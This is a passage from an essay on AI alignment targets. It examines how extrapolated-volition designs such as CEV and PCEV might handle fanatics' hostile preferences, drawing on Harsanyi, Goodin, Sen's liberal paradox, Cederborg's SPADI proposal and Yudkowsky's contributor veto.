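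The advocate therefore creates OldSteve, a person Steve might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents. He suffers horribly because of how his mind works, so nobody is torturing him. Steve would consider OldSteve a version of himself and be horrified by his suffering. The advocate can make many copies of OldSteve.

Roko replied that this is only a problem if the advocates are much more capable than the AIs that check for aggression. Cederborg said that better policing would not help, because OldSteve's creation breaks no rule. An enforcer could prevent anything cruel, even if the rules allow it, but the designers would then have to define cruelty in a way that a clever advocate couldn't get around. In *A necessary membrane formalism feature*, Cederborg compares this to keeping a clever AI in a box designed by humans. The designers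 may block every escape route they can think of, but the AI can think of others.

The analogy is weaker if the designers don't have to write the rules alone, and Roko suggested that AIs could help negotiate them. But negotiation needs a disagreement point, and Cederborg pointed out that choosing a bad one would bring back the problem in PCEV.

Roko also proposed a "cosmic block", which would let people stop other utopias from learning anything about them except the results of specific tests, such as whether torture is taking place. Under the block, Bob's advocate could not know that Steve exists. Roko conceded that the advocate might still create someone suitably similar to Steve.

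Cederborg thought that a block this thorough would require deleting a large part of everyone's memory. If Bob must forget Steve, he must also forget every conversation about Steve, and two of Steve's friends might forget why they once nearly stopped speaking to each other. The AI would then have to extrapolate people's wishes from damaged memories. A clever advocate might still find Steve from his effects on other people, or from what advocates tell each other when they arrange shared spaces.

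The proposal also has trouble with milder harm. Roko expected many people to want a utopia full of other humans, with themselves at the top of the hierarchy. The people created to fill the lower ranks might consent and enjoy their lives, although other lives would suit them better. But banning their creation would prevent lives they would have been glad to have. Roko saw no neat boundary here and thought informed consent came closest, perhaps with a test of how much of someone's existence is miserable.

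### Paying to stop other people

Some people will still object to what happens in other utopias. Roko proposed letting them stop any computation by giving up as many resources as its owner was spending on it. The system would then destroy both amounts. Both sides would lose resources, so they would have a strong reason to negotiate. Nobody would need to attack ELYSIUM to stop something inside it.

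Cederborg replied that people who don't need many resources lose very little by doing this. If everyone has an equal share, ten people can give up nine of their ten shares to shut down nine other people's utopias completely, which kills those nine people. The ten then live on a tenth of a share each.

An upper bound on utility makes this worse, because people who are satisfied with a little can use the rest to destroy others. If 1% of a share gives each of the ten attackers 90% of everything they want, they still have more than 90% after the killings.

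A majority could do the same on a larger scale. If 55% of people gave up 45 percentage points of all resources to cancel everyone else's 45, they would destroy 90% of the total and keep the other 10%. Roko answered that a majority willing to do this would stop anyone from building a version of ELYSIUM that forbade it. Cederborg thought the majority might not care enough to do that, because people might hurt a minority when they lose nothing they value, yet not take risks for the opportunity.

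Attackers could also use the mechanism to demand that others change how they live. Roko wanted the rules to forbid threats, as the law forbids protection rackets. Cederborg replied that his attackers would be content to carry out the destruction, so a ban on threats would only make them act without warning. Another commenter suggested that an aligned superintelligence could impose equal shares of computing power. The attackers would then need another way to hurt people, because they could not cancel other people's computations.

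### Going home as the disagreement point

Separation could also be the fallback if bargaining fails. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) argues that standard utility theory lacks a natural choice for this fallback, called the disagreement point. He proposes using boundaries to find one. A boundary is whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence or a national border.

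People who fail to agree can often go home and mind their own business. This is a stable fallback only if something protects their homes from what happened in the talks, whether physically or by social convention. Critch adds that even without a convention, people might count as having agreed to respect each other's boundaries if they would have agreed to this behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew their own positions.

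This baseline can work much better than Dalrymple's, even with the same ten people and twenty cakes. Suppose that when talks fail, everyone goes home with two new cakes and nobody can interfere. Each heretic will refuse any deal worth less than two cakes, which leaves two for the fanatic. He hates this result, but refusing a deal would not change it, so his resentment earns him nothing. The table compares the baselines under the Nash rule, assuming that the AI can divide cakes:

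| What happens if the talks fail | Fanatic's new cakes | Each heretic's new cakes |
|---|---|---|
| A random dictator decides everything, and the fanatic would inflict torture worth 30 cakes on each heretic | 16.85 | 0.35 |
| A random dictator chooses among Pareto improvements | 11 | 1 |
| Everyone goes home with an equal share | 2 | 2 |

The result in the table's last row depends on the equal share. Existing boundaries enclose very unequal amounts, and if one person owned the machine that makes the cakes, that person could take all twenty home. To get the result in the table, a designer must first decide what belongs inside each boundary. Like separate utopias, boundaries also don't stop someone from hurting Steve indirectly, by hurting a mind he cares about.

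Cederborg rejects the claim that everyone would agree to such a baseline behind a veil of ignorance. People who don't want to be tortured will refuse a baseline in which heretics suffer if negotiations fail. If the baseline leaves heretics unharmed, a believer who thinks the AI must punish them will refuse it on moral grounds. Hiding the believer's position in the world from him doesn't change his morality, and a veil that did change it would turn him into someone he would find abhorrent.

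This defeats the appeal to universal agreement, but a baseline can be useful without everyone's agreement, and the designers of a CEV have to stipulate one anyway. Cederborg himself says that an acceptable baseline must be morally abhorrent to this believer, because any baseline that satisfied the believer would be far worse than extinction for most of the people he regards as heretics.

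## Disregarding hostile preferences, or giving each person control over them

If every acceptable design must go against the believer's wish to see heretics punished, the designers could leave that wish out of the calculation. Floors and boundaries limit what the AI may do to people, but they leave resentment in the fanatic's utility function. Under Dalrymple's rule, he got eleven of the twenty new cakes because of that resentment, which would not affect his share if the AI ignored it.

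### Leaving malice out of the sum

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up people's utilities, but he wanted to exclude some of them. *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* first replaces people's actual preferences with their "true preferences", the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. This closely resembles CEV's extrapolation. Harsanyi then says that some true preferences must also be excluded, and names sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

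His reason is that our duty to satisfy other people's wishes rests on goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", so we should count his wish for food but not his sadistic wishes.

This protects the victims in the earlier example, where 1% of people lost their whole utility range and the other 99% gained 0.02 each from watching. Without the pleasure of watching, nothing outweighs the victims' loss, so the AI leaves them alone.

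R. M. Hare thought utilitarians didn't need to exclude hostile preferences, because real hatred is never intense enough to outweigh its victims' suffering. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that one can always add persecutors and remove victims until the sum favours persecution. He notes that discounting hostile pleasures fails for the same reason. If they counted at 1% of their strength, each onlooker would gain 0.0002, and justifying the harm would take more than 5,000 onlookers per victim, compared with 50 at full strength. A population of 8 billion could supply that many. Tightening the bound on each person's gain has the same weakness, but giving hostile pleasures zero weight works for any number of onlookers.

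Robert Goodin's *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, calls this kind of exclusion an *input filter*. Rights are usually *output filters*, which forbid certain decisions whatever people want. Goodin points out that an output filter still lets nasty preferences influence the choice among the remaining options, as happened with the cakes. He also thinks a society shows people disrespect merely by counting a wish to degrade them, even if a right later blocks the result.

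Goodin looks to people's own preferences for reasons to ignore their hostile wishes. Some people wish they didn't have a desire, as Fred does with his hatred, and some would stop meddling in other people's lives if everyone else did the same. Goodin even finds a reason for ignoring the sadist's wishes. The sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's dignity, so his pleasure depends on a public policy of respecting his victims.

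None of this applies to Cederborg's fanatics. They endorse their hatred, and they don't need a truce with heretics who wish them no harm. They also want the heretics to suffer, which doesn't require anyone to recognise the heretics' dignity. Goodin accepts that people's self-restraint would not stop "principled malevolence", and he leaves policy-makers to filter it out. His remaining argument is Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill.

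An AI might be better than a government at disregarding hostile preferences. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher whose views Chang discusses, defended rights partly because a government can't tell from votes how much of a majority's support comes from contempt for the people affected. An AI that can extrapolate a person's volition could presumably tell how much of that person's support does.

### What else a filter removes

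Dworkin wanted to exclude all *external preferences*, meaning preferences about what other people get. He argued that including them is a form of double counting, because a person's chances would then depend on how others regard him as well as on what they want for themselves. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that excluding them is a form of undercounting, which denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang agrees that describing this as double counting assumes what Dworkin is trying to prove, but he also excludes external preferences because he thinks they conflict with equal concern for everyone.

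Dworkin's category of external preferences covers a parent's hopes for a child as well as a racist's contempt, so excluding the whole category from CEV could be disastrous. In Yudkowsky's 2004 example, selfish voters were willing to let people create and torture innocent minds, and only 20% of the population objected. Those objections are external preferences, so a filter that removed such preferences would leave nobody to object on the victims' behalf.

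Harsanyi's original list avoids this problem because it excludes only ill will, although Chang reports that Harsanyi later endorsed excluding altruistic preferences too. Chang would keep moral beliefs about the believer's own life. Otherwise a planner would have a reason to make an ascetic consume more, or to discourage environmentalists from recycling, because it would ignore the satisfaction they get from acting on their principles.

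Even the short list of exclusions has no clear boundary. In a footnote, Harsanyi presents them as a special case of ignoring illegitimate interests, an idea he takes from the philosopher Leonard Nelson. He admits that Nelson gave no clear test of legitimacy and that a satisfactory theory of it would be a major step forward. Cederborg's fanatics would say that they want justice and feel no malice toward anyone. To exclude them, the designers would have to decide on everyone's behalf how to distinguish justice from malice.

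### Letting the target decide

Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes a modified PCEV that gives part of that decision to the person the preference is about. In this version, the AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if the preference expresses concern for his well-being or he approves of the AI doing so. Everyone whose wishes the AI consults gets the same protection.

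The fanatics' wish to have Steve punished fails both tests. The preferences their delegates are allowed to represent no longer favour the maximum punishment (MP), so the delegates have no reason to vote for it. Steve's delegate can expect no votes for MP even if negotiations fail, and so has no reason to accept a lesser punishment.

Suppose a fanatic who wins the lottery would now, at worst, take all the resources and leave everyone else at neutral. The most the group can extract then falls to its proportional share, as it did under Dalrymple's floor.

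That floor also gave the believer a veto and let him gain from his resentment. Here, the AI ignores his objection to sparing heretics. In the example with ten people and twenty new cakes, the fanatic's score now depends only on how many cakes he gets. Everyone expects two cakes from the lottery, so they must share the cakes equally.

The modified rule needs an extra instruction for ties. If a fanatic's wishes about heretics no longer count, the rule treats him as indifferent to what happens to them, so the random-dictator baseline doesn't specify how he would treat them if he were selected. The designers could break the tie by consulting the heretics' own wishes.

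*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* generalizes this idea into a requirement that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. Cederborg calls this Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence, or SPADI. He argues that a clever AI that wants to hurt Steve will find a way around any rules that constrain it, so the design must protect Steve when the AI is adopting its preferences about him. Steve is one of billions of people, so he has no noticeable influence at that point unless the design gives it to him. Cederborg considers SPADI necessary for safety but not sufficient.

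He also says that without such influence, Steve has no reason to expect the AI to help him rather than hurt him. This seems too strong. Most people have little ill will toward strangers, so an AI that adds up utilities would often treat Steve well. But someone in a small and widely hated group has good reason to worry, and few people can be sure they will never belong to one.

### Dave's knuckles

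According to Cederborg, no AI that does what a group wants can meet this requirement. His proof concerns Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to stay that way. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it. The AI could change him without side effects, and nobody would regard the change as a violation of his rights. Everyone feels equally strongly, and nobody has views about personal autonomy or about whether the group should get its way. Everyone, including Dave, agrees that the group's will is to change him.

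No AI can both do what this group wants and give Dave meaningful influence over preferences about him, because the first means changing Dave and the second means leaving him alone.

The argument is valid, but the example removes everything that would normally protect Dave. Real people care about autonomy, and a CEV of real people might leave him alone for that reason, or even choose to build a successor AI that follows Cederborg's rule. Cederborg accepts that different designs can behave alike in particular cases. If everyone cared only about cheesecake, an AI that served the group would act like one built to maximise cheesecake. But he argues that a group AI would protect Dave only as long as enough other people wanted it to.

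One could also define "what humanity wants" so that each person's wishes carry extra weight in their own affairs, much as property law lets people decide what happens in their own homes. Cederborg would say the result is no longer a group AI. This part of the disagreement is about what to call the design, since both sides could accept one that overrules billions of people for Dave's sake.

Cederborg argues by analogy that serving a group need not be good for its members. If Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and let his body die, an AI that does what Gregg wants will kill all of his cells. This wouldn't mean the AI had misunderstood him, because a person and a cell are different kinds of thing. The analogy is imperfect because cells have no wishes, while a group's will has to come from the wishes of its members. But Cederborg is right that billions of people have no single will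 until someone chooses a rule for settling their disagreements, including those about which rule to use.

His own modified rule may not protect Dave either. The example leaves open why everyone wants Dave to change. If they are worried about his joints, their wish expresses concern for his well-being, so the AI counts it without his approval. Billions of kind people could then outvote him. To meet the SPADI requirement, the rule would have to define well-being in a way that lets Dave decide what is good for him, or drop the exception for concern. Without that exception, a wish to rescue a small child would count only if the child's extrapolated self approved, which it presumably would.

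### Two readers and one book

Economists knew about the conflict between personal freedom and other people's preferences long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) argued that people should be free to choose the colour of their own walls, and to sleep on their back or their belly, even if a "nosey" majority objects. He then showed that even a very weak form of this freedom can conflict with following unanimous preferences.

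Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) retells his best-known example. Two people, Lewd and Prude, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd would love to see Prude forced to read it. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
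| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Now suppose that society must rank the three outcomes, but each person gets to decide between reading the book themselves and nobody reading it. Lewd would choose to read it, so society ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Prude would choose not to, so society ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". Society also respects unanimous preferences, and both people prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so it ranks "Prude reads it" higher.

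The ranking now runs in a circle, so each outcome has another above it. No rule can give two people even this much freedom, respect every unanimous preference and still always identify a best outcome. Adding more people doesn't help, because the same circle appears if they too would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, whatever else they want.

Sen and Cederborg show that guaranteeing people control over their own affairs can conflict with deferring to what people prefer overall. Sen's result is more surprising because individual control overrides a unanimous preference. If Lewd and Prude exercise their freedoms, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would have preferred the reverse. In Dave's case the group is not unanimous, since Dave objects. Sen's conclusion follows from precise conditions, while Cederborg's depends on what counts as doing what a group wants.

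Sen's freedoms settle which of two outcomes ranks higher, whereas Cederborg's rule removes hostile preferences before the outcomes are ranked. The rule ignores Lewd's wish to make Prude read the book and Prude's wish to stop Lewd from reading it. Lewd still wants to read it and Prude still doesn't, so Lewd reads it. This avoids the circular ranking, but the AI has chosen an outcome even though both of them, by their full preferences, prefer another.

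The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that any standard of fairness that depends on anything besides people's utilities must sometimes make everyone worse off in this way. Chang answers that people can waive their rights, so fairness matters only when somebody wants to invoke it and never blocks a change that everyone prefers.

Cederborg's rule allows something similar, because a preference about Prude counts if Prude approves. Prude could let the AI count Lewd's wish about him if Lewd does the same, and both would get the outcome they prefer. People could then trade approval. A fanatic might offer a heretic resources in return for permission to hurt him a little. The heretic could refuse without risk, because the fanatic could no longer threaten anything worse. But a heretic who otherwise expected few resources might still accept.

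### Which preferences are about Steve

To apply the rule, the AI has to know which preferences are about Steve. On a narrow reading, a preference is about him if he, or a group he belongs to, is part of what the person wants. On a broad reading, it is about him if satisfying it would change his life. The table shows how the two readings treat four wishes, assuming that Steve approves of none of them and that none expresses concern for him:

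| Wish | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Steve should suffer | Ignored | Ignored |
| The AI should be just, which its holder thinks requires punishing heretics | Counts | Ignored |
| A vast temple should stand where Steve lives | Counts | Ignored |
| The street should be quiet, although Steve plays the drums | Counts | Ignored |

The narrow reading excludes too few preferences. The second wish is behind the believer's veto, since he cares what kind of AI is in charge. The third involves no ill will but could be just as dangerous. If 1% of people wanted to use the whole Earth for their temple, and everyone else thought losing the Earth was 99 times as bad as their best future was good, the temple-builders would have exactly as much leverage as a hostile 1%.

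On the broad reading, hardly any wishes would count. Goodin describes the same difficulty in the liberal idea of a private sphere. In the nineteenth century, James Fitzjames Stephen objected to John Stuart Mill that if private actions are those that affect nobody else, there aren't any. Mill's own definition relied on interests that people have a right to have protected. Goodin says a private sphere defined by rights can't be used to justify them. Cederborg's rule would similarly need a prior account of which effects on Steve are his business.

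A further problem is that a utility function scores whole outcomes, not separate wishes. If the fanatic's utility is his own cakes minus Steve's cakes, the AI can delete the second term. But suppose he values a cake at 1 when Steve has none and at 0 when Steve has one too. To remove his concern with Steve's cake, the AI has to assume something about whether Steve has one. If it assumes that Steve has none, the fanatic still wants a cake, and if it assumes that Steve has one, he doesn't. The designers would have to choose the assumption. Many ordinary wishes, such as the wish to win a race, have the same form.

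People may also describe the same wish differently. Lewd might say that the novel would do Prude good, which would make his wish a form of concern. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has extended Sen's theorem to people who describe and understand the same events differently. Chung proved that the conflict can still arise, although some had hoped that such differences would ease it.

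### Minds outside the group

The rule protects only the individuals whose wishes the AI consults. But if the fanatics want the AI to torture newly created minds because it would hurt Steve, the AI ignores that wish because it is about Steve. Ignoring such wishes also removes the motive for creating OldSteve, the suffering near-copy of Steve that Roko's rules failed to block, as long as the wish for an ethical AI that punishes heretics counts as being about Steve.

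But some people may want to torment others for enjoyment and not care who the victims are. A wish to fill a planet with newly created people and torment them refers to nobody who exists yet, so the rule as stated doesn't exclude it. Such a wish also gives the sadists leverage over anyone who cares about the victims, of the same kind that the temple-builders have.

Extending the right of approval to future minds would be difficult because they can't approve of anything before they exist, and whoever designs them could choose minds that will approve. The AI could instead ignore any wish about a future mind that doesn't express concern for that mind's well-being. This would stop the sadists, but it would also ignore a couple's wish for a child to carry on the family name, unless they also expressed concern for the child's well-being.

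### Punishment and self-defence

Many wishes to harm people are less repugnant than the fanatics'. Suppose a man has murdered a woman's son, and she wants him in prison. Her wish is about him, he doesn't approve of it, and she has no concern for his well-being, so Cederborg's rule gives it no weight, while the murderer's wishes for his own life count as much as anyone's.

Her wish for safety still counts, because it is about herself. The AI can restrain a dangerous man to protect her without counting anybody's wish to see him suffer. A superintelligence that can prevent violence will rarely need punishment as a deterrent. The rule therefore allows self-defence but excludes retribution, the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not their suffering does any good.

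Many people believe in retribution, and Hart's complaint about undercounting has more force here than it does with sadists. A designer could add an exception for just punishment, but Cederborg's fanatics think punishing heretics is just. The exception would need a list of crimes, or a court whose judgments the AI accepts, and people would disagree about both.

Fanatics might also rephrase their demand as a wish about themselves by saying that they can't be happy while heretics go unpunished. In a similar case, Chang would let people who object to pornography on moral grounds keep it out of their own surroundings, but he would not let them stop other people from using it. By the same standard, the AI could make sure the fanatics never meet a heretic, but it would not have to hurt heretics to please them.

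### A check by the contributors

Yudkowsky's 2016 article on Arbital proposes filtering preferences differently, and only if the first result turns out badly. He considers the possibility that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, are "selfish bastards" who, like the voters in his 2004 example, would let people create and hurt artificial minds. They would enjoy this power so much that their preference for it could outweigh the minority's objections even in a parliament.

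His procedure first works out everyone's CEV. It then extrapolates the project's contributors, who vote yes or no on the result but can't amend it. If they vote yes, the AI goes ahead. Otherwise, it works out a fallback version based on everyone alive, but discards the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they held unchecked power. The contributors vote on that version too. If they reject it, the AI shuts down, and the project either thinks again or follows a course agreed in advance.

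Like Harsanyi, Yudkowsky removes parts of people rather than whole people. He describes the filter as a kind of poetic justice. The fallback leaves out the side of a person that would have disregarded everyone else if it had the power. If acting unilaterally is acceptable, she can't object when the contributors do it to her. This answers Hart's complaint better than Dworkin did, because it relies on a principle the excluded person would have applied to others.

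The check would probably stop Cederborg's lesser punishment, since most contributors would be among the heretics. It is less likely to stop milder exploitation, because Yudkowsky wants the contributors to judge whether the result is too horrible to allow in an absolute sense, not whether they could get something better. Suppose a hostile 1% uses a harm ratio of 99 to take all the resources, leaving everyone else at neutral. That future is a terrible waste, but for most people it is no worse than if nothing had happened, so the contributors might let it through. They would be even more likely to accept the roughly 2% that the same group gets under the Nash rule. If they accept, the filter on selfish power never operates, because it applies only after a rejection.

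When the filter does operate, it has to test for concern for everybody's welfare. A weaker test could miss a fanatic who cares deeply about fellow believers, or someone who extrapolates other people's wishes accurately in order to invert them. Many ordinary people might fail the stricter test, because unlimited power could make them careless about strangers. In Yudkowsky's scenario, 90% of humanity would lose some influence.

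The filter would also have to be very accurate. If 1% of people are hostile and it misses one in a hundred of them, the hostile share falls to one in 10,000. At a harm ratio of 99, the most they could take falls from everything to 1%. But without a floor on utility, even this small group could take everything.

The procedure lets the contributors block the future that everyone else's extrapolated wishes would produce, and if they block both versions, control returns to the project. Yudkowsky tries to limit the temptation to misuse this power by using their extrapolated selves and deleting their strategic reasons. He would weight their votes by contribution, and suggests considering how much each person did relative to what they could have done, which might give a poor volunteer as much say as a rich funder. But the contributors' CEV also needs a rule for combining wishes, and he doesn't specify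 one. If a weighted majority decides, anyone with more than half the weight can veto a future alone. If approval must be unanimous, every contributor can, including a fanatic who rejects any future that spares heretics.

Cederborg also warns that if the designers' definition of extrapolation is faulty, a veto held by extrapolated people may fail just when it is needed, because their judgment depends on that definition. In Yudkowsky's procedure, the same mistake could corrupt both the result and the contributors who are supposed to reject it. Cederborg adds that a project can attach such a veto to any goal, so the veto doesn't help the project choose one.

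### Leaving fanatics out

A simpler proposal is to exclude fanatics from the CEV altogether. If hardly anyone would still want eternal torture after reflection, the AI would exclude very few people, and few others would object, since fanatics are unpopular. Exclusion would also reverse the incentive to become hostile, because people who adopted a wish to harm others would lose influence.

The main worry is that exclusions make it harder for people to agree on what the AI should do. According to Arbital, one purpose of CEV is to give people with different values something they can all support before anyone knows the result. Yudkowsky compares such people to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, but both could accept one that works out the answer from evidence. Counting everyone is similarly easier to agree on,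 since nobody can easily persuade the rest that their own wishes deserve special treatment.

Once the designers exclude one group, every other group has a reason to propose its own exclusions and to fear being next. Rival religions could each call the other's members fanatics, and governments could do the same to their opponents. People who expect to be excluded also have little to lose by sabotaging the project or building their own AI.

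How many people would expect to be excluded depends on the test. If the AI excluded people for their present opinions, and the punishment survey's lowest national figure, 11%, held worldwide, it would exclude nearly 900 million people. A test applied after extrapolation would exclude fewer, and many believers might accept it because they expect reflection to prove them right. Others would recognise themselves in the description of a fanatic and oppose the plan from the start.

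Excluding fanatics would also leave them without delegates of their own. Some people may want fanatics punished for their fanaticism, just as Cederborg's animal-rights activist Jeff wants people punished for eating meat. If the AI consults only those people, they could have the fanatics tormented without bargaining with them or getting their approval, even though the design was meant to stop people from tormenting heretics.

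Excluding certain kinds of preferences, rather than certain people, avoids that danger and might be easier to agree on. Under Cederborg's rule, a fanatic would lose his say over what happens to heretics but keep his say over his own life, and he would have the same protection from people who hate him. A believer who thinks punishing heretics is a sacred duty would still refuse these terms, though he might accept them if he also feared what a rival faith would do to him.
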